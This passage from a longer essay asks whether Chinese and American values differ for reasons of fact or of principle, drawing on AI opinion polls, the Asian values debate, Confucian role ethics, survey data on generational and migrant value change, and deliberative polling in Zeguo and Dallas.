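Most questions in these polls are about expectations, and on those the two publics are far apart. Americans are similarly divided among themselves. Stanford HAI reports that 73 percent of American AI experts, but only 23 percent of American adults, thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. For AI's effect on the economy, the figures were 69 and 21 percent. American experts are therefore about as optimistic as the Chinese public. The experts may know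 more about AI or have more to gain from it, and either could produce a gap this large between people from the same country.

American opinion has also changed quickly. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, about twice as many Americans were more concerned than excited as were more excited than concerned. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Basic values rarely change that fast. Countries also usually differ little in their answers to the World Values Survey's questions about science and technology. If Chinese people valued technological progress much more than Americans do, we would expect a larger difference in those answers.

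But expectations can result from enthusiasm as well as cause it. Someone who likes AI because it makes their country powerful may also predict that it will create jobs. Some answers could reflect either values or beliefs. For example, 76 percent of Chinese and 38 percent of Americans told Ipsos they were comfortable with AI doing most of the screening of job applicants. Americans may think that a person deserves to be judged by another person, or they may just think AI makes more mistakes.

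Researchers could separate the two in several ways:

- **Compare people with the same expectations.** If Chinese and Americans who predict the same effects on jobs, prices and privacy are equally enthusiastic, the gap is mostly about expectations. Ipsos and Edelman could test part of this with the answers they already have.
- **Specify the outcome.** Pollsters could ask whether people would want AI that doubled everyone's income but ended most paid work, or that halved crime by monitoring everyone. Differences in the answers would mostly reflect values, as long as people accepted the scenario.
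- **Change the expectations.** Researchers could give randomly chosen people in both countries the same evidence about AI's effects on employment. If their attitudes to AI moved closer together, expectations would account for at least part of the gap.

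## Do Confucian and liberal ethics disagree in principle?

In surveys, Chinese respondents give more weight than Americans to duty, harmony and security. Some politicians and philosophers trace such differences to Confucianism and liberalism. Confucianism puts family duties and good character at the centre of ethics, while liberalism holds that every individual has rights that governments must respect. If the two traditions disagree in principle, their followers could still disagree after settling every question of fact.

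### The Asian values debate

In the early 1990s, the leaders of Singapore and Malaysia began to argue that Western ideas of rights and democracy didn't suit Asia. China's army had crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, and the two leaders feared that American pressure on China over human rights would destabilize the region, according to *Review of Doh Chull Shin's new book Confucianism and Democratization* (2012).

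In the Bangkok Declaration, published as the World Conference on Human Rights' *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993), Asian governments accepted that human rights are universal and that nothing can justify violating them. They also asked the world to bear in mind "national and regional particularities", rejected human rights as a condition for development aid, and gave each state the main responsibility for protecting rights. Much of this concerns who may enforce rights, and someone could accept every right on the United Nations' list and still oppose foreign pressure. Asian campaign groups disagreed with their governments about sovereignty. In a statement released before the declaration, they argued that international solidarity with the struggle for human rights in Asia did not encroach on it, as Green Left's *Human rights* reports. Their later *Asian Human Rights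 Charter* (1998) called "Asian values" a thin disguise for authoritarianism.

Lee Kuan Yew, who had led Singapore for three decades, made the best-known case for Asian values in a 1994 interview with the journalist Fareed Zakaria, in *Culture Is Destiny*. His argument has four steps:

1. East Asians see a person as part of a family and a wider society, and Westerners see a separate individual.
2. People can enjoy their freedoms only in an orderly society.
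3. America has expanded individual rights at the expense of order, and the results include drugs, guns and violent crime.
4. East Asian countries therefore shouldn't have to adopt the American system.

Lee gave the example of drug testing. Police in Singapore could demand a urine sample from anyone who seemed to be on drugs, while in America such a test would violate the person's rights.

Step 2 is mostly a claim about means, because Lee defended order as the way to give everyone the most freedom. A liberal could share that aim but doubt that it requires Singapore's methods. The argument also depends on the premise that people who put family first can't also want free speech and fair elections, and Lee offered little evidence for that.

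Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who later became president, replied in *Is Culture Destiny?* (1994) that Asian governments did not leave family life alone. South Korea made households attend monthly meetings to hear government directives, and Singapore regulated even chewing gum. Kim also argued that Asia had democratic ideas of its own. In the fourth century BC, the philosopher Mencius ranked the people above the king and said they could overthrow a ruler who governed badly, almost 2,000 years before John Locke made a similar argument in England. Confucian scholars had a duty to protest when a ruler went wrong. Kim accepted that Europeans invented modern elections, but noted that they also developed the free market, which Asian countries had adopted with great success.

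Lee and Kim even quoted the same Confucian maxim, which goes from cultivating oneself to caring for one's family, then to governing the country, and finally to peace under heaven. Lee took it as a call for self-reliance because it starts with the person and the family, while Kim thought it described the moral duties of rulers.

Kim's history is open to challenge. A right to overthrow a tyrant is much weaker than a right to choose one's government or remove a mediocre one. Kim also credited China's civil service examinations with guaranteeing equal opportunity, but acknowledged that the candidates came from an aristocracy of little more than a tenth of the population. According to a 1998 lecture published by the Institute for Corean-American Studies, almost all scholars regard traditional Confucianism as undemocratic or anti-democratic. Still, to answer Lee, Kim only had to show that a Confucian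 could find reasons in the tradition to support democracy, and the duty to remonstrate is one such reason.

The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Human Rights and Asian Values*, questioned the whole contrast between East and West:

1. The belief that everyone should be free combines two ideas, that freedom is valuable and that all people should have it equally.
2. Before the Enlightenment, no tradition anywhere championed democracy and political freedom in the modern sense, so we should look for the separate ideas behind them.
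3. Those ideas appear in both places. Aristotle valued freedom but excluded women and slaves. In India, Kautilya valued it for the upper classes, and the emperor Ashoka called for tolerance of everyone in the third century BC.
4. Arguments for order and discipline also appear in both places, in Plato and St Augustine as well as in Confucius.
5. Since both traditions contain authoritarian and liberal strands, neither can justify authoritarian rule just by being Asian or Western.

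Sen's evidence is mostly about India, so it is less useful for comparing China and America. His Chinese examples are Buddhism and some sayings of Confucius, such as the advice to tell a ruler the truth even if it offends. A defender of Lee could grant that both traditions have liberal and authoritarian strands but maintain that the authoritarian strand was stronger in China. In an earlier essay, Carnegie Council's *Thinking About Human Rights and Asian Values* (1996), Sen allowed that a gap might exist today but argued that any hard division over liberty must have recent causes.

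### Are people their roles, or do they have rights first?

Lee's first step, that a person exists within a family, has a more careful philosophical version called Confucian role ethics. Rosemont and Ames (2016) argue in *Confucian Role Ethics* that relationships make people who they are. Henry Rosemont imagines asking Confucius "who am I?" and hearing that he is first of all the son of Henry and Sally Rosemont, then a husband, a father, a friend and a teacher. He doesn't play these roles as an actor would. In his view, hardly any separate self is left once all his roles and their connections have been listed, and he would literally become a different person if his wife died.

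Duties then come with the roles. Being a teacher, for example, already brings a standard for doing it well or badly. Teachers learn what to do by following good examples and paying attention to particular students, with little help from general principles. People first learn within the family to care about others, and they gradually extend that concern to people outside it.

Liberal ethics starts instead from rights that every human being has, whatever their sex, age, nationality or family. A role can add duties but can't cancel those rights. For example, a prisoner has a right not to be tortured even if nobody in the prison has any relationship with them. Rosemont is equally opposed to torture, but thinks that the free, independent individual is an unrealistic picture of a human being and a poor basis for ethics.

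Liberals can reply that they don't need that picture. Rosemont argues that rational, self-interested individuals will never clean up the streets of New York, because each would rather leave the work to others. But someone who has rights needn't be selfish, and a person whose whole identity comes from family and friends can still have a right not to be tortured. Rosemont and Ames also blame the emphasis on individual freedom for inequality, since libertarians use it to argue against redistribution. But other liberals, such as John Rawls, also start from individual freedom and argue for redistribution, so the inequality may come from a particular interpretation of freedom.

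A harder problem for role ethics is that some roles are bad, such as those of master and slave, or of a wife in ancient China who had to defer to her husband. If duties come only from roles, it is unclear how anyone could object to the role itself. *Role Ethics and Criticism* points out that Ames already judges how people perform their roles by standards such as harmony and growth. One could condemn slavery by those standards, but they would then serve much the same purpose that rights do for a liberal.

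It is also hard to say how much Confucian ethics requires people to do for strangers. Mencius wrote that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, whoever the child's parents were. Some scholars take this to mean that concern for others doesn't depend on family ties. Rosemont and Ames answer that people develop such feelings within families. They may be right about how people come to care, but that doesn't settle how much people owe to someone they will never meet.

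### The stolen sheep

A passage in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, shows where the two views conflict. A governor praises a man who reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that among honest people in his village, fathers and sons cover for each other.

On a simple rights view, the owner has the same right to the sheep whether the thief is the son's father or a stranger. That right doesn't by itself require the son to go to the police. Many liberals think children have special duties to their parents, and few think that every citizen must report every theft. But they would find it hard to accept a solution in which the owner never got the sheep back.

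Rosemont and Ames think the son of the sheep thief should ask how to repair the damage while keeping a good relationship with his father. Since Confucian children must also protest when a parent does wrong, Rosemont and Ames assume that the son would try to compensate the owner. They compare the case to finding out that your child has been shoplifting. Most parents would take the child back to the shop to make amends before they thought of calling the police. One objection is that the thief here is a grown man, who may refuse to make amends. Rosemont and Ames reply that strong families and communities would produce fewer thieves, but that doesn't help an owner whose sheep has already been stolen.

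Chinese philosophers also disagree about the passage. Liu Qingping argues that putting family first denies victims justice and encourages corruption. Guo Qiyong answers that family affection is how people learn to care about anyone else. Rosemont and Ames side with Guo, but they would call the police in an extreme case of violence within a family. They also accept that without more general ideals, family feeling can turn into nepotism. In *The Sage of Singapore*, Lee told Gardels that Confucian loyalties had decayed into nepotism in mainland China.

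With those concessions, a Confucian and a liberal could agree that the son should return the sheep and argue with his father, but not report him to the police. They would find it harder to agree about another case, in which Mencius considers what the legendary emperor Shun should do if his father killed a man. Mencius says that Shun should let the judge make the arrest, then give up the throne and secretly carry his father away to live by the sea. Shun may not use public office to protect his father, but as a son he must help him escape, and the victim's family gets no justice. Most liberals would reject that, and no further facts about the case would settle the disagreement.

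Sen takes the sheep passage to show that two supposedly Asian values, loyalty to family and obedience to the state, can conflict. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, the Communist Party encouraged children to denounce their parents. But a 2012 reform barred Chinese courts from forcing a defendant's parents, children or spouse to testify at trial. American federal courts protect spouses but generally not parents and children, so on this point Chinese law now gives more weight to family loyalty.

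### Rights as a fallback, and rule by the able

Several philosophers have tried to combine the two traditions. In *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), the Hong Kong political theorist Joseph Chan argues that governments should help people live good lives, a view called perfectionism, but should also respect rights. He thinks citizens and officials should ideally act from trust and concern, with rights as a fallback to protect people when trust fails. Similarly, in a good marriage neither partner appeals to legal rights, but if one becomes cruel, the other needs them.

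Critics worry that rights offer weak protection if they are only a fallback, because the stronger side will always say that the relationship is fine. Chan can answer that the rights are always in force and that the weaker side decides when to use them. If so, citizens in Chan's state would have much the same legal protection as citizens in a liberal one. Chan and liberals would still disagree about why rights matter and whether the state should promote a particular idea of the good life. Chan also favours elections, but would add a second chamber of parliament whose members are chosen for experience and character.

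Daniel Bell, a Canadian political theorist who has long taught in China, departs further from liberalism. In *The China Model* (2015), he defends political meritocracy, in which citizens elect local leaders but examinations and past performance determine who governs the country. Bell argues that voters are often badly informed and neglect people who can't vote, such as foreigners and future generations. These groups include most of the people a long-run future would affect.

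But unelected leaders can neglect them too, and citizens would have no peaceful way to remove leaders who did. Evidence also conflicts on whether China promotes officials on merit. A 2005 study by Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that provincial leaders were more likely to win promotion if their economies grew faster. In 2012, Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found that ties to top leaders helped people rise in the Party's Central Committee, but found no sign that growth did. Bell accepts that China falls well short of the ideal. Evidence about which system governs better could settle only part of this dispute, because some liberals value an equal say for its own sake.

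Some Confucian philosophers reach liberal conclusions. Stephen Angle, an American philosopher, builds on the work of the twentieth-century Chinese philosopher Mou Zongsan. In *Contemporary Confucian Political Philosophy* (2012), Angle argues that if everyone can grow in virtue, everyone needs the chance to take part in public life, and even a wise ruler must accept legal limits. Sungmoon Kim, a political theorist in Hong Kong, argues that East Asians now disagree about how to live and need democracy to settle their disputes fairly. Critics may say that these philosophers have simply added modern liberal ideas to Confucianism, but liberals have revised their own tradition too. Locke, for example, refused to tolerate atheists, and liberals now do.

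### What do the philosophers show about citizens?

A disagreement between the two doctrines is weak evidence that the two peoples disagree, because few Americans have read Locke and few Chinese people could explain role ethics. The philosophers don't divide by nationality either. Rosemont and Ames, who firmly reject individualism, spent most of their careers at American universities, while Liu, who attacks the priority of family, is Chinese.

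Ordinary Americans also give family loyalty more weight than a strict rights theory would suggest. In 2021 Laura Soter and colleagues at the University of Michigan published four experiments in which about 2,000 people considered what to do if someone they knew committed a crime. Participants thought they should do more to protect people close to them than to protect others, and expected to do even more than they thought they should. Their moral views were therefore between those of Confucius and the governor, and they expected to behave more like Confucius's villagers.

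Doctrines may still influence people who have never studied them, through proverbs, schools and laws. In *Confucianism and Democratization in East Asia* (2012), the political scientist Doh Chull Shin used the Asian Barometer and the World Values Survey to look for such an influence in China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Vietnam. People who were more attached to Confucian political ideas were more likely to want a government that put the community's economic welfare before individual freedom. But people who were more attached to Confucian social ideas were generally more trusting and tolerant, traits that tend to help democracy.

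These surveys can't show how many people are Confucians in a philosopher's sense. One Asian Barometer question asks whether children should do what their parents ask even if the demand is unreasonable. A person who says yes counts as more traditional, but in the *Classic of Family Reverence*, an ancient Confucian text, Confucius rejects that idea and tells sons to protest when their fathers are wrong. Many people outside East Asia, including many religious Americans, would also say yes. The question measures support for obedience, which a well-read Confucian might value less than the average respondent does.

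## Do the differences shrink with wealth, new generations or new institutions?

Differences in values matter less in the long run if they come from circumstances that are already changing. Most older Chinese people grew up poor, and nearly everyone in mainland China went to school under the Communist Party. Values that come from poverty may fade as people who grew up more comfortably replace older generations, and values that come from Party rule may fade under another government.

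### What modernization theory predicts

Modernization theory holds that economic development changes what people value. Ronald Inglehart developed the best-known version in the 1970s. It has three steps:

1. People care most about what they can't take for granted. Those who worry about food, illness or violence put income and order first, while those who feel safe give more weight to autonomy, tolerance and having a say.
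2. People form these priorities mainly before adulthood and mostly keep them.
3. A country's values therefore change mainly because people who grew up secure gradually replace people who didn't.

Step 2 means that becoming rich later doesn't have the same effect on values as growing up secure. A Chinese woman born in 1958 lived through a famine as a small child. She may now own a flat and draw a pension, but according to the theory she will still care more about order and savings than her granddaughter does. Recessions and booms also shift everyone's answers for a while.

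In a chapter of Zhong and Inglehart's book, Yu Yan explains that people's sense of security depends on welfare, peace and health as well as income, and that rapid growth can make people feel less secure if jobs disappear.

The theory implies that young Chinese and young Americans should differ less than old Chinese and old Americans do, and that the national gap will close slowly. If adults are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80, only one in sixty is replaced each year. The change will be slower in China because births there fell from more than 20 million a year around 1990 to fewer than 10 million a year since 2022.

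Suppose AI made everyone in both countries rich and secure in a single year. People born that year would take two decades to reach adulthood. They and those born after them would make up half of all adults after 50 years and all adults after 80, or later if medicine lengthened lives. Long before then, people who grew up before the abundance would have made many decisions about AI.

Whether the gap would ever close completely depends on what else causes it. We can write a generation's average as

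priority given to autonomy = country's starting point + effect of a secure childhood

If the effect of wealth on values levels off once people feel safe, abundance would bring both publics to that maximum, and only the difference in their starting points would remain. *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture* suggests that starting points matter a lot. In its data on 495,011 people in 110 countries, younger generations had become more individualist, but roughly half of the variation in national orientations was lasting and unique to each country.

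Abundance might also fail to make people feel secure. Someone who has lost their job to AI and lives on payments from a government or a company may be well off but afraid that the payments will stop. If step 1 is right, their children could grow up valuing order over autonomy.

### Do younger Chinese people have different values?

Yan tested the theory with an index from 0 to 5. Respondents choose the most important national aims from several lists, and score a point for choosing each of five aims, such as protecting free speech or giving people more say at work. They score nothing for choosing aims such as economic growth, stable prices or strong defence. The table shows average scores from surveys between 1995 and 2018.

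| Year of birth | China | Taiwan | Hong Kong | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.78 | 2.06 |
| 1956–1965 | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.96 | 2.09 |
| 1976–1985 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 2.23 | 2.26 |
| After 1986 | 1.53 | 2.05 | 2.73 | 2.48 |

Younger Chinese people score higher than older ones, but they aren't closer to Americans of their own age. The gap between the countries is 0.90 points in the oldest group and 0.95 in the youngest. This is evidence against the theory, but not decisive, because a Chinese person born in 1990 grew up in a country that was still much poorer than the United States. People born after about 2005 would be a better test, but they were too young for these surveys.

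Age is another problem. Young people may differ from old people because they belong to a different generation or just because they are young. Researchers try to separate three effects: age, period (the year of the survey) and cohort (the year of birth). But the three are tied together:

year of survey = year of birth + age

If a single survey finds that support for free speech is one point lower for every ten years of age, people may become less supportive as they get older, or each generation may be more supportive than the one before. Repeating the survey helps but doesn't solve the problem, because a steady trend in age, birth year or survey year can always be rewritten as trends in the other two. Every estimate that separates the three therefore depends on an extra assumption, for example that all birth years within a generation have the same effect.

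In Yan's model, which makes that assumption, cohort mattered more than period, and scores fell by about 0.01 points with each year of age. Over 50 years that is about half a point, more than the difference between the oldest and youngest Chinese groups. So much of that difference could disappear as today's young people get older. University education added 0.46 points compared with no schooling.

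### Authority, sex and gender in China

Particular attitudes haven't changed steadily either. The table combines figures from John James Kennedy's chapter in the same book. It leaves out the 1990 survey, whose sample was about 70 percent urban although most Chinese people then lived in the countryside.

| Share of Chinese respondents who said | 1995 | 2001 | 2007 | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
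| Greater respect for authority would be good | 41% | 53% | 43% | 41% | 61% |
| Homosexuality is never acceptable | 81% | 82% | 62% | 48% | 67% |
| Divorce is never acceptable | 13% | 56% | 52% | 31% | 39% |
| Children suffer when their mother works for pay | – | 89% | – | 42% | 60% |

China grew richer throughout this period, yet at the end respect for authority was higher and acceptance of divorce was lower than at the beginning. *Chinese social value change and its relevant factors* (Gao, Wang and Tam, 2024) also found that attitudes to authority became more favourable between 1990 and 2012. That was mostly before Xi Jinping took power, so his policies can't be the only cause.

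Kennedy attributes the conservative turn after 2013 to official campaigns for nationalism and traditional families. The share who didn't want neighbours of a different religion also rose, from 9 to 31 percent, and the share who didn't want unmarried couples next door rose from 18 to 40 percent. The campaigns could explain such large changes on so many subjects in five years, but so could a change in how interviewers chose people or read out the questions.

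Another survey gives some reason to doubt the reversal on homosexuality. *Study reveals evolving sexual attitudes in China* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes Jiangrui Liu and Hui Yang's analysis of seven rounds of the Chinese General Social Survey between 2010 and 2021. Acceptance of homosexuality and premarital sex fluctuated but generally rose. Communist Party members were more conservative about sex than other people, so the public's views may be a poor guide to the views of China's rulers.

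*Diverging Age–Period–Cohort Patterns in Attitudes toward Non-Marital Sexual Behaviors in China*, which uses the same survey, found that the generation of the Cultural Revolution was the least tolerant. It also found that acceptance of same-sex relations has kept rising among younger generations, led by women. But the generation that grew up after China's economic reforms began in 1978 was the most accepting of sex before or outside marriage, and people born after 2000 were more conservative about it. Increasing security can't easily explain why one generation would become more liberal about homosexuality and less liberal about premarital sex.

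Chinese attitudes to women have changed less than we would expect from economic growth. From 1995 to 2018, the share of respondents who agreed that men make better political leaders stayed at about half, and the share who rejected the idea that university matters more for boys stayed above 70 percent. *Typological differentiation and influence mechanisms of gender role attitudes among Chinese women* cites research showing that women's own views moved back toward tradition between 2000 and 2010. Men and women gave similar answers about leaders in 1995, but by 2018 women were clearly more likely than men to reject the claim that men are better. If that continues, the average could hide a growing disagreement between young men and young women.

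Only 8 percent of Chinese parents chose obedience as an important quality for children in 1990 and 6 percent in 2018, a smaller share than in the United States. More than three quarters chose independence in both years. Chinese people can apparently want independent children and more respect for authority at the same time.

A generation's values may also reflect the politics of its youth. *Do Xi's Children Support the Government More than Ever?* (Yeo 2022), a master's thesis based on the Chinese General Social Survey, found that support for restrictive government policies fell from the generation raised under Mao to the one raised under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor. Support returned to the Mao generation's level among people raised under Xi, even though they had by far the richest childhoods. This fits the evidence that Chinese textbooks changed students' political views, and it suggests that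 what a government teaches can outweigh the effect of growing up secure.

### Are the world's values converging?

In 2024 the psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev published the broadest test of whether countries' values are becoming more alike. They used World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and chose 40 values questions that had appeared in every wave. For each question, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread in each wave.

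The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for questions about tolerance and self-expression, and its growth had no clear link with how closely a question related to religion and tradition. From the first wave to the last, the spread increased by 141 percent on whether homosexuality can be justified, 94 percent on prostitution, 61 percent on euthanasia and 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. Countries in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more tolerant, while averages in Asia and Africa hardly changed.

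Values could appear to diverge just because different countries took part in each wave, so Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had taken part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, had become more alike. The link between countries' geographic closeness and the similarity of their values roughly doubled, from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh.

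These results are evidence against the simple prediction that trade, films and growth will make everyone's values the same, and against the idea that wealth has the same effect everywhere. Richer European countries had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but income made no clear difference in Asia and Africa. Jackson and Medvedev compare Canada and Hong Kong. Income per person in both places rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 by 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half.

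But the comparison matches Hong Kong and Canada on current income, and Inglehart's theory is about conditions in childhood. Most Hong Kong residents over 50 grew up much poorer than Canadians of the same age. If countries follow the same path at different times, we would expect them to diverge temporarily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acceptance in one country rises from 10 to 30, 60, 80 and then 85 percent over successive decades, and another country follows the same path 20 years later. The gap would grow from 0 to 50 points and then shrink. The slowdown after the 2000s could mean that the gap is reaching its peak, though it hasn't clearly begun to shrink.

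Other results depend on which countries and values researchers choose. *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* compared 18 countries in the late 1990s and early 2010s and found a general shift toward the values of rich individualist countries. The countries became more alike in the qualities parents want in children, but individual traits changed in different ways.

China's values have been changing more slowly than before. *Cultural Churn* measures each country's cultural distance from itself in the previous survey wave. China's distance was 0.043 between 1995 and 2001 and 0.016 in the latest interval, close to the American figure of 0.015. By the conversion used earlier, this equals a shift of about 21 percentage points on an evenly split yes/no question in the first interval and 13 in the latest. Across 71 countries, values tended to change faster where income grew faster,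 so an AI boom might speed up change in China again. These figures don't show whether China would move toward the United States.

Wealth may also let people live more fully by the values they already have. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* calls this the seed theory, because wealth acts on a culture like water on a seed. With more money, an American might choose to live alone, while a Chinese couple might buy the flat next to their parents. The essay reports that the link between rice farming and collectivism within China was weak in 1990 and stronger in 2020, after decades of economic growth. The evidence is thin, because the measure of collectivism comes from census figures, which also depend on housing and migration. But if the theory is right, wealth from AI could make the two countries less alike.

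### What do Taiwan and Hong Kong show?

Taiwan and Hong Kong share much of mainland China's cultural heritage but have had different institutions. Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945, and the Nationalists then ruled it as a one-party state until it became a democracy in the late 1980s and 1990s. Britain ruled Hong Kong until 1997. The table also includes South Korea and Japan. All figures are from the latest completed wave of the World Values Survey.

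| Share who said | China | Taiwan | Hong Kong | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater respect for authority would be good | 61% | 19% | 23% | 18% | 2% |
| Divorce is never acceptable | 39% | 14% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Homosexuality is never or mostly unacceptable | 83% | 46% | 32% | 72% | 18% |

People with a Confucian heritage therefore don't necessarily respect authority or condemn divorce. Scores on the index of national aims also support this. Taiwanese and mainland Chinese born before 1945 scored almost the same, but among those born after 1986, the Taiwanese scored half a point higher. The two groups' values seem to have diverged as their circumstances did.

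Attitudes toward homosexuality in Taiwan changed much as Inglehart's theory implies. The share of people who said homosexuality was never acceptable fell from 64 percent in 1995 to 23 percent in 2012. Cheng, Wu and Adamczyk (2016), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Homosexuality in Taiwan, 1995-2012*, found that tolerance rose mainly because younger generations replaced older ones, and partly because people changed their minds. Taiwan legalized same-sex marriage in 2019, which may have changed minds too. In government surveys, support for same-sex marriage rose from 37 percent in 2018 to 60 percent in 2021, far too fast for new generations to explain.

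It is hard to tell how much of this comes from democracy. Taiwan is also about three times as rich per person as the mainland, avoided the Cultural Revolution and spent 50 years under Japan. South Korea is a rich democracy, yet most of its people disapprove of homosexuality. The same party has ruled Singapore since independence, but Singapore is culturally closer to the United States than Taiwan is. Wealth, education and the use of English may explain as much as elections do. In Hong Kong, many people fled the mainland or had parents who did, and people who flee a government probably liked it less to begin with.

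Some attitudes survived the change of institutions. Tianjian Shi, who began surveying mainland China and Taiwan in 1993, found that people in both tended to see authority as a hierarchy. This tendency gave the Communist Party legitimacy on the mainland but caused tension with democracy in Taiwan. In the attitude studies described earlier, Taiwanese participants differed from North Americans on collectivism more than mainland participants did. Wealth and elections evidently don't remove a sense of duty to one's group, at least within a generation or two, although those studies relied mostly on students.

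### What happens to people who leave China?

Emigrants come under new institutions even if those in their home country stay the same. In 2011 Benjamin Cheung, Maciej Chudek and Steven Heine surveyed people who had moved from Hong Kong to Vancouver, asking how strongly they identified with Canadian and Chinese culture. People who had spent more years in Canada identified more with Canadian culture, but only if they had arrived young. Identification with Chinese culture didn't depend on age at arrival or time in Canada.

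This supports the idea that people absorb a culture most easily while growing up, and shows that they can take on a new culture without giving up the old one. But identifying with a culture isn't the same as sharing its values, and the study compared different people at one time instead of following the same people for years.

Evidence from the United States suggests that a sense of family duty persists beyond the immigrant generation. In 1999 Andrew Fuligni, Vivian Tseng and May Lam published a survey of more than 800 American high school students with Chinese, Filipino, Latin American and European backgrounds. Students with Asian and Latin American backgrounds felt a much stronger duty to help, respect and support their families than those with European backgrounds. The differences were about as large among students born in America as among those born abroad. But the students were still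 living with their parents, and may have come to feel differently after leaving home.

Lack of religion also seems to persist after migration. In a 2022–23 Pew survey, 56 percent of Chinese Americans had no religion, about twice the share among all Americans. Attitudes to the Chinese state seem less durable. In the same survey, only 41 percent of Chinese Americans had a favourable opinion of China, while most other large Asian American groups viewed their ancestral homelands favourably.

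Selective migration makes all these comparisons hard to interpret, because people who leave a country differ from those who stay. The sociologists Jennifer Lee and Min Zhou reported in 2015 that about half of Chinese immigrants to the United States had a university degree, compared with 4 percent of adults in China. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the average person in China scores 4 out of 10 on support for free speech, while future emigrants score 5 before they leave and 6 after 20 years in America. Comparing these emigrants with people in China would suggest that living in America raised their support by 2 points, although it raised it by only 1.

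The bias can also make values look more durable than they are. If emigrants come from unusually close families, or those who dislike American life go home, the emigrants left to survey won't be typical. Emigrants may also preserve the customs of the China they left while customs in China change. Some of this selection bias carries over to their American children, whose upbringing depends on what their parents were like.

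Better studies could remove much of the bias:

- **Survey people before they leave.** Researchers could then compare each emigrant's later answers with their own earlier ones.
- **Use visa lotteries.** Winners and losers have both chosen to apply, so chance alone decides who moves. The main American lottery excludes people born in mainland China, but researchers could use lotteries elsewhere.
- **Compare siblings.** If a family moves when one child is 5 and another is 15, both have the same parents, and neither chose when to go. A difference in their adult values would be better evidence of the effect of age at arrival, though birth order could still matter.

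Research on other migrants suggests that selection isn't the only explanation. In 2011 Erzo Luttmer and Monica Singhal found that immigrants in Europe tended to share their birth country's views on how much governments should redistribute income. Selective migration couldn't easily explain this, and the pattern was still strong among immigrants' children.

### Which differences look durable?

Trust in the government and respect for authority seem to depend most on institutions. They differ sharply between China and Taiwan, and they shift with what schools and the media teach. They could therefore change quickly under another government, but they could also last as long as the Party does, no matter how rich China becomes.

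Attitudes to divorce and homosexuality seem to depend on wealth, education and generation as well as on government. On both, a richer China could plausibly come to resemble Taiwan or Japan over several decades, even under its present rulers. China's strong preference for security over freedom may also weaken, since the youngest generations in Taiwan and Hong Kong give much more weight to free speech and having a say than their elders did. But young mainlanders had shifted much less by 2018.

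Duty to family and group looks more durable, because it appears in rich, democratic Taiwan and among the children of immigrants in America. The evidence on religion is mixed. Chinese Americans are still much less religious than other Americans, but in Taiwan only about a quarter of adults told Pew in 2023 that they had no religion. Low religiosity on the mainland may therefore be due as much to Communist rule as to Chinese tradition.

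## Would people agree more after reflection and deliberation?

People can also change their values by thinking about them, even if their wealth and government stay the same. Deliberative polls offer some evidence of how reflection affects people's views. Organisers survey a random sample of the public about a subject, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss it in moderated groups and question experts, and then survey them again. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, devised the method in 1988 and has helped run such polls in the United States and China.

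### A Chinese township ranks its projects

Zeguo is a manufacturing township in eastern China. In 2005 its officials listed 30 possible projects, including roads, parks and sewage works. The full list would have cost 137 million yuan. The officials had about 40 million, and promised to fund the projects residents rated highest.

In *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (Fishkin, He and colleagues, 2010), 235 of 275 randomly chosen residents completed surveys before and after one day of discussion. They met in groups of about 16, led by local schoolteachers trained not to reveal their own opinions, and confidentially rated each project from 0 to 10.

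Average ratings changed significantly for 12 of the 30 projects, when chance alone would produce one or two such changes. Ratings for two sewage plants each rose by about 1.6 points, while the rating for the second stage of a park meant to improve the town's image fell by 1.7. Ratings tended to rise more for projects that would benefit more of the township (a correlation of 0.66). The local Party secretary hadn't expected the enthusiasm for sewage treatment or the low ratings for image projects. But 84 of the 92 deputies in the local congress approved the list, according to Stanford Magazine's *It's Their Call*, and the township built all 12 top-rated projects.

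The shift toward projects that served the whole township suggests that discussion made people more public-spirited. But the organisers drew their sample from the household registration list, which would normally leave out migrant workers, about half of the people living in Zeguo. Two thirds of the participants were men, and the study had no control group. Zeguo held further polls in 2006 and 2008. The Communist Party newspaper Study Times reported that 175 of the 197 people selected for the 2008 poll, on the township's budget, took part.

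### American voters spend a weekend together

America in One Room was much larger. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from a national random sample spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without taking part. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the 26 proposals that divided Republicans and Democrats most sharply. The table shows five of them, with average support from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

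| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | 4.2 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 8.6 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

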